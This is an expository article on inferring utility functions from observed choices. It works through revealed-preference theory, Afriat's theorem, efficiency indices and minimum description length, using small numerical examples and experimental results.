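# Inferring Utility Functions from Behaviour by Minimum Description Length

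## Choices, utility functions and description length

Inferring a utility function from behaviour means working out what an agent wants from the choices it makes, such as the purchases of a shopper, household or firm. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Many utility functions usually agree with the same list of choices. Economists tend to narrow the field by assuming a form in advance, for instance that utility is a weighted sum of the quantities consumed, and then estimating the weights. Another method, minimum description length, counts the bits needed to write out each candidate explanation and the behaviour it leaves unexplained, and prefers the candidate with the shortest total. The ideal version of that count uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

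The method combines the theory of choice and utility from economics with the theory of description length from statistics and the mathematics of computation. The two theories developed separately.

### Utility as an order

Suppose a person always takes tea over coffee and coffee over water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because someone who takes the option with the highest number behaves identically under both. Choices between options with known outcomes therefore fix only the order of the values, and economists call such utility ordinal. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f, and the claim that tea beats coffee by more than coffee beats water has no meaning in terms of these choices. A choice between a sure coffee and a coin flip between tea and water also reveals something about the gaps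 between the values. With such gambles, the standard theory of choice under risk fixes utility up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if the agent can compare any two outcomes and its comparisons are transitive. For a finite list of outcomes, these conditions are also sufficient, because the outcomes can be ranked from worst to best and numbered in that order.

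Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, traces the theory of consumer choice back to the 1870s, when its founders treated utility as a felt quantity of pleasure. By the 1930s and 1940s economists had reduced it to a ranking, partly because nobody could observe the pleasure. Paul Samuelson wanted to go further. At the start of his 1938 paper, he complained that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain behaviour only in a circular sense. (A shopper bought the bread because it had more utility for her, and we know it had more utility because she bought it.) The economist Isaac, in his lecture notes, describes Samuelson's aim as freeing the theory from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", and adds that by 1947 Samuelson had come to accept that the two approaches could complement each other.

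Samuelson's proposal became known as revealed preference. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who buys bundle x when bundle y was no more expensive reveals a preference for x over y. Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and she buys four loaves and one cheese for 6. One loaf and two cheeses would have cost 5, so she has revealed a preference for the bundle she bought. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that a consumer who reveals a preference for x over y does not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, warns that the name covers a family of sharply different theories. The most useful branch for inferring utility functions starts from Afriat's theorem, which states exactly when some utility function rationalises a finite list of purchases,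 meaning that it ranks each purchase at least as high as anything else the consumer could have afforded at the time.

### The choice rule

A utility function ranks outcomes, but turning it into behaviour requires a procedure called a choice rule. One such rule, "take the option with the highest utility", is so familiar that economists often leave it unstated.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, show how inferring preferences from choices can fail when a person does not maximise utility. They describe a man who has a clear notion of what makes him happy, which a perfect instrument could even measure, but who acts to minimise his happiness. He may have a mental problem, or follow a rule of thumb unrelated to his desires. His choices are perfectly consistent, so an economist who studies them will find a preference relation that he appears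 to maximise, but it will be the exact opposite of the one he has. Minimising u and maximising −u lead to the same action in every situation, so no record of choices, however long, can distinguish them.

Rubinstein and Salant's minimiser is an extreme case, and their other examples are closer to ordinary life. In one, a traveller choosing among hotels first strikes out any hotel for which another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then picks from the rest by a more complicated comparison. Suppose hotel b has more stars and a lower price than hotel c, and in the second stage she would take a over b, and c over a. Offered all three, she strikes out c and takes a. Offered only a and c, she has no reason to strike out c, and takes it. No ranking of the three hotels, combined with "take the best", yields both choices, because the best hotel on the full list is also the best on any shorter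 list that includes it. Rubinstein and Salant call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a ranking can rationalise choices of a single option from finite sets exactly when they satisfy it. Yet the traveller is systematic, and they show that an economist who has her procedure in mind can recover both stages from her choices.

An observer can also misidentify the options a person is choosing between. Suppose a manager receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes the top one, which is candidate A's. An observer concludes that the manager prefers candidate A, but he only prefers whichever file is on top.

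Researchers who try to learn rewards from human behaviour must also account for the difference between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses the notation π = p(R), where π is the agent's policy (its complete behaviour in every situation under consideration), p is the planner, or choice rule, and R is the reward, or utility function. An observer sees at most π, so anyone who reports a utility function has also adopted a choice rule, whether or not they mention it.

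### Programs as descriptions

The old advice to prefer the simpler explanation is vague without a way to measure simplicity. *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) begins with a simple example. An unknown machine accepts strings of one, three, five and nine zeros, and rejects the empty string and strings of two and six zeros. One possible model just stores these seven results. A two-state device that accepts every string of odd length fits them equally well, and it also gives a believable answer for seven zeros, which the stored list does not.

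They also retell a story that gives reason to be cautious about short theories. A girl on her first train journey eats her first bananas. At the first bite the train enters a tunnel, at the second it comes out, at the third it enters another, and so on to the end of the bag. She tells her grandfather that odd bites of a banana make you blind and even bites cure you, a short theory that fits everything she saw.

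To make "short" precise, Li and Vitanyi measure descriptions as computer programs. A million ones in a row is a long string with a short description, since a line of code prints it. A million coin flips will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that U(p) = x,

where p ranges over programs and U is the reference language, the fixed programming language in which the measuring takes place. The language must be universal, meaning that it can express any computation at all. Anything that one can write down as a string of bits has a complexity in this sense, including a year's purchases, a ranking of outcomes or a choice rule in the form of code. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y for free.

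Most strings have no short program because there are too few short programs to go around. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−9) programs of n−10 bits or less, so fewer than one string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a record of choices that compresses a good deal.

The measure seems to depend on the language, and it does, within limits. Take two universal languages, A and B. Somebody can write an interpreter for B in A, a program that reads B-code and runs it. Put that interpreter in front of the shortest B-program for x, and the result is an A-program for x. So K in language A exceeds K in language B by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument with the languages swapped gives a bound in the other direction. Hence the invariance theorem:

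|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where c depends on the two languages and not on x. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff each proved this independently.

The theorem is more reassuring the smaller c is relative to the data. If the interpreters are 5,000 bits long, c is negligible for a file of ten million bits. But fifty yes-or-no choices can be recorded in fifty bits, and with so little data the theorem places no useful limit on how differently two languages may rank rival explanations. According to the tutorial, the shortest hypothesis may then depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. This is a problem for inferring utility functions, because one person's recorded choices often make a small file.

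A second obstacle is that no program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then a short program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program consists of the routine for K, a loop and the number one million, perhaps a few thousand bits in all, and yet it prints a string that by construction no program of a million bits or fewer can print. (If the routine for K is itself enormous, a larger number will do, since writing a number down takes only about as many bits as its logarithm.)

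One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has so far printed x and halted. This length falls over time and eventually reaches K(x), but, as Li and Vitanyi point out, nobody can know at any stage how large the remaining error is, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x and halt.

### Code lengths and prior probabilities

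A prefix code is a set of code words none of which is the beginning of another. The words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form one, and a reader can split 110010 into 110, 0 and 10 without separators. Of all long bit strings, a fraction 2^−L start with a given code word of L bits, and these fractions cannot add up to more than one across the code. This is Kraft's inequality. In the example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so shortening one of the four words would require lengthening another.

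Positive numbers that add up to at most one can be treated as probabilities. Every prefix code therefore defines a prior, an assignment of probability before any evidence, in which an object with an L-bit code word has probability 2^−L. Conversely, given a distribution P, the Shannon-Fano code is a prefix code in which the word for x is at most two bits longer than −log P(x), with logarithms to base 2. A preference for short descriptions is thus equivalent to a prior that favours some hypotheses, and an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Li and Vitanyi illustrate this prior with a computer that is fed fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of L bits is 2^−L. For these probabilities to add up to at most one, the programs themselves must form a prefix code, and K normally refers to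 the version of the measure with this restriction.

Many longer programs can print the same object x as its shortest program does. By the coding theorem, summing 2^−L over all the programs that print x gives the same answer, in bits, as using the shortest one alone, to within a constant.

None of this proves that the world favours short programs, but Ray Solomonoff did prove a bound on prediction error. His result covers any sequence of bits from a process that a computer could simulate. If the process's true distribution μ is unknown, each bit can be predicted using the universal prior, which mixes all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. The expected squared difference between these predictions and those made using μ, summed over the entire infinite sequence, is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2. For a process whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits, that is about 347. The guarantee applies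 to the mixture of all programs, whereas somebody who wants to name the agent's utility function has to pick one. It also covers only forecasts of the next bit, and accurate forecasts don't necessarily identify the process that produced the sequence.

### Two-part codes

Behaviour is seldom perfectly regular, so a useful description must allow exceptions. A two-part code first encodes a hypothesis H and then the data D given H, using L(H) + L(D | H) bits in total.

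Suppose someone drinks tea on 90 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other ten. Copying out the record takes 100 bits, one for each morning. A two-part code can begin with the number of tea mornings, which takes about 7 bits. There are roughly 17 trillion ways to place ten coffee mornings among a hundred, so specifying the right one takes about 44 bits. The total is 51 bits, about half the length of the plain copy. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* gives a general formula of the same form, which adds the length of the model's description, K(M), to the length of an index that picks out the data D among the possibilities the model leaves open. Any such code is itself a description of D, so it can't be shorter than K(D), apart from a constant.

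Li and Vitanyi describe two extremes that save no bits. A hypothesis that contains the whole record leaves nothing for the second part to encode, but makes the first part as long as the data. An empty hypothesis takes no bits, so the second part has to encode the whole record. The best hypothesis lies somewhere between, and Bayes' rule leads to the same choice. The probability of H given D is proportional to P(D | H) × P(H), so maximising it also minimises −log P(D | H) − log P(H), which is the sum of the two code lengths.

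With Kolmogorov complexity in both places the result is what *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls ideal MDL. Nobody can run it, because nobody can compute K. Jorma Rissanen, whom Solomonoff's ideas inspired, replaced K with code lengths that statisticians can calculate. For a model with k adjustable parameters and n observations, his criterion is to minimise

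−log P(D | θ) + ½ k log n,

where θ stands for the fitted parameter values. With 1,024 observations each parameter costs 5 bits, and an extra one has to save more than that elsewhere to be worth including. Chris Wallace and his co-authors, who did not know Solomonoff's work, arrived at a related principle called minimum message length. It also reads code lengths off probabilities. The main difference lies in the prior, which Wallace's method asks the statistician to state openly, while Rissanen looked for codes that would not rest on anybody's beliefs. Under either method "shortest" means shortest in a code that a person chose, and the invariance theorem offers no protection there, since it applies only to universal languages.

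The usable versions can still work. Li and Vitanyi report an experiment in which a program learned handwriting from one person's 186 drawings, three of each of 62 letters and digits. The program had to choose how finely to sample each drawing. Finer sampling made the stored prototypes longer but left fewer errors to correct. The total description was shortest at a sampling interval of eight, at which the program classified 98.2% of the training drawings correctly. On 62 new drawings by the same person, it classified every character correctly at intervals of five, six and seven. The interval with the shortest description was therefore close to the best settings but slightly off, though one writer and 62 test drawings are limited evidence.

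### Which utility function to believe

Some utility function fits any record of choices if the modeller is free to decide what counts as an outcome. The modeller can assign 1 to whatever the agent did in each situation and 0 to everything it might have done instead. Combined with the rule "take the highest", this function reproduces the record perfectly, and the same method would work for a roulette wheel. Like the device with the seven stored verdicts, the function only copies the data and doesn't predict the next case.

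There are also many candidates that are more sensible. Suppose the agent has chosen A over B, and C over D. Of the 24 strict rankings of these four outcomes, six agree with both choices. Three of those put A above C, and the other three put C above A. Relabelling 3, 2, 1 as 100, 2, 1 is harmless because it keeps the ranking the same, but these two groups of rankings predict different choices when the agent is offered A and C.

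Getting a utility function out of observations is therefore close to trivial, and the hard part is compressing the result. The table of ones and zeros takes about as many bits as the record it copies, so it doesn't shorten the description. A short function that accounts for most of the choices, with a list of the few exceptions, may save a great deal. Solomonoff's theorem lends some support to treating brevity as a reason to expect more choices of the same sort. It is much less clear why brevity would be a reason to believe that the agent wants what the function assigns high numbers to, since the man who minimises his own happiness has about as short a description with either sign.

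## How revealed-preference economics finds a utility function

The table of ones and zeros can reproduce any record because the modeller can define its outcomes freely. Economists who study purchases instead define an outcome as a bundle of goods, and assume that a bundle has the same utility on every shopping trip and that more of a good is better than less. Under these assumptions, some purchase records fit no utility function, so economists can test whether a record fits one before they try to find it.

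Revealed-preference economists have two standard ways of finding a utility function. The non-parametric procedure makes no further assumptions about the function and constructs it directly from observed purchases. The parametric procedure starts from a formula with a few unknown numbers and estimates them.

### Testing for consistency

On occasion i, a consumer faces prices p_i and buys bundle x_i. Another bundle x_j would have cost her p_i·x_j at those prices. Her purchase reveals a preference for x_i over x_j when p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i. If x_j would have been strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because she could have bought x_j and spent the change on a little more of something.

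Such comparisons can form chains. For example, she bought x_1 when she could have afforded x_2, and x_2 when she could have afforded x_3. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain that returns to its starting point and contains a strict step. It allows cycles without a strict step, since she may be indifferent between the bundles. Samuelson's weak axiom compares purchases only in pairs, whereas GARP applies to cycles of any length.

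Checking GARP takes little computation. A standard algorithm that works out the indirect comparisons from the direct ones needs on the order of N³ steps for N purchases (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*). In using the check, the analyst assumes that the consumer chooses the best bundle she can afford, that her tastes did not change between purchases, and that the record has the right prices and all the relevant goods.

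### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function then rationalises the list, and at least one such function is continuous, increasing and concave. (Concave means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities.) The converse also holds, so GARP is exactly the condition for a rationalising utility function to exist. Both are equivalent to a third condition, which is the one that makes the theorem useful. For each purchase there must be a number U_i and a positive number λ_i such that

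U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i p_i·(x_j − x_i) for every i and j.

U_i is the utility of purchase i, and λ_i is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the consumer on that occasion. The inequality limits how much better x_j can be than x_i. At the prices p_i it would have cost p_i·(x_j − x_i) more, and the extra utility can't exceed that sum converted at the rate λ_i. Once somebody has found the numbers, a utility function follows at once:

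u(x) = the smallest, over all i, of U_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i).

Any utility function implies GARP because utility never rises along a chain of revealed preferences and falls at every strict step. A cycle with a strict step would therefore give some bundle a lower utility than itself.

The constructed function works because it ranks no bundle she could afford above the one she bought. Its value is the minimum of a set of expressions, one for each purchase. At the bundle x_i, the expression for purchase i equals U_i, and by the inequalities no other expression is lower there, so u(x_i) = U_i. Any other bundle x that she could afford on that occasion has p_i·(x − x_i) ≤ 0. Its expression for purchase i is therefore at most U_i, so the minimum, u(x), is also at most U_i.

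The hard part is getting from GARP to the numbers. Krishnamurthy gives a short argument for the case without ties, in which no other bundle on the list costs exactly as much as the one she bought, at the prices she faced. In that case, there must be some purchase at whose prices all the other bundles would have cost more. Otherwise, one could move from any purchase to a bundle that was cheaper at that purchase's prices, and keep doing so. Since the list is finite, this would eventually lead back to an earlier purchase, forming a cycle that GARP forbids. Call the purchase with the cheapest bundle at its own prices n, and suppose the numbers for the others have already been found. We can choose U_n low enough to satisfy all the upper limits on it, then choose λ_n large enough that U_j ≤ U_n + λ_n p_n·(x_j − x_n) for every other j, because all these cost differences are positive. We can therefore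 start with a single purchase, for which any numbers will do, and add the rest one at a time. The result also holds with ties, but the proof is longer.

In practice a computer finds the numbers by linear programming. For 25 purchases that means 50 unknowns and, by Krishnamurthy's count, 625 inequalities. He also points out that, by the theorem, if any utility function rationalises the purchases, a concave one does, so no finite record of choices from ordinary budgets can show that somebody's utility isn't concave.

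### One record, two utility functions

A buyer chooses how much to buy of two goods, a and b. At prices (1,2) she buys (4,2), meaning four units of a and two of b, and at prices (2,1) she buys (2,4). Each time she spends 8, and the other bundle would have cost 10. She could not afford either bundle when she bought the other, so her purchases reveal no preference between them and GARP holds trivially.

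The function u = ab rationalises both purchases, because someone who maximises it spends half her money on each good, as the buyer did. But u = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) rationalises them equally well. At prices (1,2), a bundle costs a + 2b, so no affordable bundle can have a utility above 8, and (4,2) reaches 8. Other affordable bundles also reach 8, but rationalising a purchase only requires that none be better. The same reasoning with the goods swapped covers the other purchase. This second function is Afriat's construction with U_1 = U_2 = 8 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1.

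Now let the prices be (1,4) and her income 8. If she maximises ab, she buys (4,1). If she maximises the minimum, she spends everything on the cheap good and buys (8,0).

Other values of the Afriat numbers also work. With both λs equal to 1 and U_1 = 8, any U_2 from 6 to 10 satisfies the inequalities, so (2,4) may be better than (4,2), worse, or just as good. Krishnamurthy therefore predicts a set of bundles, all those that would use up the new budget and still satisfy GARP alongside the consumer's earlier purchases. Those purchases narrow the set for budgets near the observed ones, but may not narrow it at all for others. At prices (1,4) and income 8, the set is the entire budget line, because she can't afford either earlier bundle and so no choice could contradict them. At prices (1,1) and income 6, she can just afford either one, and only bundles on the budget line from (2,4) to (4,2) satisfy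 GARP. Under both utility functions, she would choose the midpoint, (3,3).

To get one function instead of a set, an analyst can pick a central point among the admissible numbers, and Krishnamurthy lists several ways to do this, such as taking the centroid. These are geometric conventions, and none is based on how easy a function is to describe. In general, Afriat's function also needs two numbers for every purchase, in addition to the prices and bundles, so its description grows as fast as the record it is supposed to explain.

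### When a record fails

If the buyer instead takes (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1), she buys more of whichever good is more expensive. Each bundle costs her 10 when the other would cost 8, so she reveals a strict preference for each over the other. Her choices violate GARP, and no utility function that increases with the quantities rationalises them.

Failing GARP doesn't show how inconsistent a buyer's choices are, so economists usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. This is the largest number e between 0 and 1 for which GARP holds when the analyst multiplies each budget the buyer spent by e. At e = 0.8, the buyer's budget of 10 becomes 8, so the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper and the contradiction disappears. The contradiction remains at any higher value of e, so her index is 0.8.

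Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of waste, meaning that the consumer spends more than she needs to reach her utility targets. In the example, both bundles have utility 8 under u = ab. At prices (1,2), she paid 10 for (2,4), but the cheapest way to get a utility of 8 was to buy (4,2) for 8. She wasted a fifth of her money on each trip.

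She may not be confused, though. Of all the bundles that cost exactly 10, (2,4) has the smallest value of a² + b² at prices (1,2), and (4,2) has the smallest at prices (2,1). She may be a systematic person who has to spend the money and would rather not have the goods. GARP excludes her because the test assumes that more is better.

A single large inconsistency can lower the index more than many small ones, and the index doesn't identify the purchases responsible. Houtman and Maks proposed finding the largest subset of purchases that satisfies GARP, which in this case contains one of the two. Their approach comes closest to a two-part code, with a rule for most of the record and a list of exceptions, but it discards a whole purchase even when a tiny adjustment to the budget would have removed the inconsistency. Another measure is the profit that a trader could make from the inconsistency.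 A trader could buy (2,4) for 8 at prices (2,1) and sell it to her for 10 at prices (1,2), then buy (4,2) for 8 at prices (1,2) and sell it to her for 10 at prices (2,1), for a total profit of 4.

### How consistent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on this question with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each adult made 25 decisions. For each one, the computer drew a random budget line, and the subject chose a combination of points in a blue account and a red account from that line. Each account had an equal chance of determining the payoff. At the end, the computer picked one decision to pay out, at four points to the euro. The points in each account serve as the goods, and the slope of the line as their relative price.

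The average efficiency index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues report in their online appendix that 269 subjects (22.8%) had no violations and 534 (45.2%) scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian once suggested. They add that no natural threshold exists. They also simulated 25,000 subjects who chose at random on each line, and these averaged 0.659. More than half of the real subjects scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones.

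People with more education and higher incomes were more consistent, and younger people were more consistent than older ones. Households also had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person mainly responsible for their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the index measures more than how carefully people clicked on budget lines in the experiment.

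A subject can be highly consistent and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point into the blue account, whatever the prices, passes GARP perfectly because her choices maximise u = a. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by switching to red. Choi and colleagues note that GARP does not test whether what a subject maximises is reasonable. They also suggest that some subjects may be consistent because they follow a simple rule to cope with a complicated task. In that case, the preferences the analyst recovers may not be the subject's own.

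### Tests that are hard to fail

A record can also pass because failure was unlikely. Someone with no preferences might pick a random point on each of the two budget lines faced by the earlier buyer, whose purchases satisfied GARP. These choices violate GARP only if each falls on the third of its line that lies inside the other budget. The chance of that is one in nine, so this person passes eight times out of nine.

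If income on the second occasion is 14 instead of 8, the budget lines cross close to the axis, and the chance of a GARP violation falls to about 4%. If it is above 16, the second line lies entirely outside the first, and no two choices can violate GARP. Household spending records may resemble this if incomes grow while relative prices change little.

In 1987 Bronars proposed measuring the power of a revealed-preference test this way, as the probability that a random chooser would fail it. By that standard the Dutch experiment had the maximum power, since every simulated subject had at least one violation. With 25 budget lines, there are 300 pairs of choices that could contradict each other, and violations can also come from longer cycles.

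The random chooser is a weak benchmark, because a real person with muddled preferences may choose far less randomly. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) reviews the alternatives. In 2013 Andreoni and co-authors drew the artificial choices from those that real subjects had made. For records without violations, they also asked how far the budgets would have to shift to produce one. In 2011 Beatty and Crawford, building on an idea of Selten's, compared the set of behaviours the theory permits with the set of all possible behaviours, which requires no model of an irrational consumer. If the theory permits nearly everything on a given set of budgets, the fact that it fits the choices is little evidence for it, just as a hypothesis that permits most of the possible records doesn't shorten the second part of a code.

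Gauthier and colleagues take the alternative to be any demand that changes smoothly with prices and income. They compare a shopper who makes ten faultless grocery purchases to a student who might have passed a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. If the analyst knows a limit on how fast demand can change and samples budgets at random, then with enough observations any demand function that fits them must be close to the true one, even at unobserved budgets. A consumer whose demand is far from that of every utility maximiser will then probably fail the test. The theorems give the size of departure from utility maximisation that the test can detect with a given sample size. Gauthier and colleagues describe them mainly as existence results, because the limit on how fast demand can change may be hard to determine in practice.

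### Assuming a form

The parametric procedure instead assumes a form for the utility function and then uses the consumer's choices to estimate its unknown parameters. The Cobb-Douglas form, u = a^θ b^(1−θ), has one unknown, θ, which is the share of the consumer's spending that goes to a. The buyer of (4,2) and (2,4) spent half her money on each good both times, so θ = ½, and the fitted function ranks bundles exactly as ab does.

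A more flexible form, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), is u = (θa^ρ + (1−θ)b^ρ)^(1/ρ). Its second parameter determines how strongly the ratio of quantities responds to the ratio of prices:

a/b = (θ p_b / ((1−θ) p_a))^σ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ).

The buyer chose a/b = 2 when b cost twice as much as a, and a/b = ½ when a cost twice as much as b. The only CES parameters that fit both choices are θ = ½ and σ = 1, which make the function Cobb-Douglas. The two purchases therefore determine both parameters and predict (4,1) at prices (1,4), where GARP ruled out nothing.

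Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion for gambles. The utility of a payoff c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln c when γ = 1, and a higher γ means more caution. If a and b are the points bought in two equally likely accounts at prices p_a and p_b, as in the Dutch experiment, an expected-utility maximiser chooses a/b = (p_b/p_a)^(1/γ). Under this model, the same two purchases give γ = 1.

Real choices rarely fit a utility function exactly, so analysts often model them with the logit choice rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its utility. If someone drinks tea on 90 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other 10, the estimated utility of tea is higher than that of coffee by ln 9, or about 2.2. The analyst estimates the utility function by finding the parameters that make the whole record of choices most probable. Every record has some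 probability under this rule, so the inconsistent buyer's choices, which fail GARP outright, only fit the model poorly.

Economists have good reasons for working this way. Their samples are small, and an enormous number of utility functions fit two purchases, or even 25, but a form with two parameters still gives a usable estimate. Such a form can also be easier to work with. A Cobb-Douglas consumer's demand takes one line to write down, while Afriat's function requires an optimisation at every new price.

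Economists also often want the parameters themselves. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) observe that economists who study saving want the discount factor, and those who study risk want a measure of risk aversion. An arbitrary function that represents the same choices would not be enough. Much of applied economics concerns counterfactuals, meaning what people would buy under a tax or tariff that nobody has yet imposed. These usually involve prices outside the observed data, where non-parametric bounds on demand can span the whole budget line.

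When the fit is good, it is easy to overlook how much the assumed functional form contributes. No CES function ranks bundles as min(a + 2b, 2a + b) does, so an economist who assumes CES has given that function a prior probability of zero before looking at any purchases. A preference for short descriptions would only make it less probable than its competitors by some number of bits, and enough purchases could still outweigh that penalty.

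### Recent methods

Newer methods try to keep the economic theory while placing fewer restrictions on the form of the utility function. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) presents an algorithm called PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning). PEARL first checks whether the purchase record satisfies GARP and, if it doesn't, relaxes the comparisons by Afriat's efficiency index. The analyst supplies a functional form and starting values for its parameters. For each purchase, the algorithm then finds the cheapest bundle with at least as much utility, under the current function, as the one the consumer bought. If the function were right, no such bundle would cost less than she spent, so the algorithm treats any gap between the lowest cost and her spending as an error. It adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the sum of these gaps.

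In the two-purchase example, we can start from a Cobb-Douglas function with θ = 0.8. Under that function, the buyer could have done as well as (4,2) by spending about 6.60 instead of 8, so the error is about 1.40. The error for (2,4) is the same, which makes the total about 2.8. The total error shrinks as θ moves towards ½, where it reaches zero.

PEARL can also use a neural network in place of a formula. Grześkiewicz constrains the network's weights and building blocks so that utility is concave and increases with the quantities, as the theory requires, and suggests training it first on the values from Afriat's construction. In her simulations, PEARL recovered the true parameters when it used the correct functional form, and the network predicted demand with near-zero error when the data had no noise. She reports that with noise added, the network clearly outperformed machine-learning methods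 that predict demand directly. But apart from the noise, the simulated consumers maximised utility, which is the most favourable case for a method built on that assumption.

Grześkiewicz also hopes to avoid an old problem in estimating demand. Prices may rise because people want a product more, in which case simply comparing prices and quantities misstates how buyers respond to price. The usual remedy is to find outside influences that shift prices without shifting tastes, and by her count k goods require at least 2k of them. PEARL instead holds the utility function fixed and treats every departure from it as a change in taste or some other shock. How well this separates the effects of price and taste depends on how well the assumed function describes the consumer, and the analyst must still choose between Cobb-Douglas and a network with far more parameters.

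Engineers have also adopted the non-parametric tools. Krishnamurthy applies Afriat's theorem to radars that adapt to what they are tracking. A drone's manoeuvres serve as the prices and the radar's allocation of effort as the bundle, so an observer can test whether the radar is maximising a utility function and estimate that function. Unlike most economists, this observer sets the prices and can choose budgets that cross. The radar's designers can make its utility function harder to estimate by giving up a little performance so that its behaviour only barely satisfies Afriat's inequalities.

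More data do not always remove the remaining ambiguity. Chambers and colleagues show that even where theory makes a utility function unique up to harmless changes, a sequence of estimates can agree with ever larger records of choices and still converge to the wrong function. For example, suppose the agent's true utility function is u and the estimate after k choices is u/k. Every estimate ranks the options correctly, but the estimates converge to a function that is zero everywhere and so ranks no option above another. Their positive results concern choices between payments that depend on uncertain events, where more money in every event is better. For several standard theories of such choices, they prove that any experiment that recovers the agent's preferences also recovers the utility function in its usual form, including the agent's beliefs and attitude to risk.

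## Scoring a utility function by its description length

A Cobb-Douglas function with one fitted share and an Afriat function with two numbers for every purchase may fit the same record. To compare them, an analyst has to weigh how well each one fits against how much it takes to write down. Minimum description length measures both in bits:

score = L(U) + L(rule) + L(choices | U, rule).

L(U) is the length of the utility function and L(rule) is the length of the choice rule. The last term is the length of the extra information needed to reconstruct every choice from the function and the rule. The method selects the candidate with the lowest total. Computer scientists had applied the principle to other kinds of rule long before. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, applied it to decision trees, which classify cases by a series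 of questions.

### The procedure

The analyst first fixes the data and the options. An outcome might be a bundle of goods, or a bundle on a particular date. If dates count, a utility function can reward whatever the agent did that day. The analyst also decides what the reader of the description already knows. This usually includes the options on each occasion, since the aim is to explain what the agent chose rather than what was available. With two options each time, listing the choices directly takes one bit per choice.

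The analyst should settle on a reference language before looking at the choices. Otherwise she could give her favourite utility function a one-symbol name and make it the shortest candidate. Less blatant versions of this problem are hard to avoid. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, there is only one reasonable way to encode the data under a hypothesis that assigns them probabilities, but there is no uniquely reasonable way to encode the hypothesis itself, which can be long in one code and short in another. Rissanen early on proposed choosing the code that minimises the total length in the worst case, but this is often impractical. The tutorial recommends a language narrow enough that the analyst can always compute the shortest description in it, but broad enough to compress many of the regularities she might expect. Any such language will miss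 some regularities. For instance, a language that can refer only to quantities of goods has no short description for a person who alternates between the first option and the second.

The analyst then writes down the utility function in this language. Many formulas give the same ranking (a + 2b and 2a + 4b, for example), and she counts the length of only the shortest one she can find. Next she encodes the choice rule. If "take the highest" is the only rule in the language, it takes no bits, but the analyst has then assumed it instead of inferring it. A two-stage rule, like that of the traveller who first strikes out inferior hotels, would take more bits.

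The last step is to encode the choices that the function and rule fail to predict. One way is to list the exceptions. Another is to use a rule that gives every option some probability, such as logit, and encode each choice in −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability of that choice. A list uses the same number of bits for every mistake, whereas logit uses about 1.9 bits when someone chooses the worse of two options whose utilities differ by 1, and about 7.2 bits when they differ by 5. Logit is more realistic if people mostly make mistakes when the options have similar utilities, but the analyst must then also describe how noisy the choices are.

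Each term prevents a different way of scoring well without explaining the agent's behaviour. Without the last term, few utility functions would score better than a constant one, which takes a single symbol to write and would not be penalised for failing to predict anything. Without L(U), the best score would go to a table that assigns 1 to everything the agent did and 0 to everything else. If the rule's length were not counted, an analyst could keep the constant function and adopt the rule "take the first option, then the second, then the second again", and so on through the whole record. The record can be copied into any of the three terms, but the copy adds about the same length in each.

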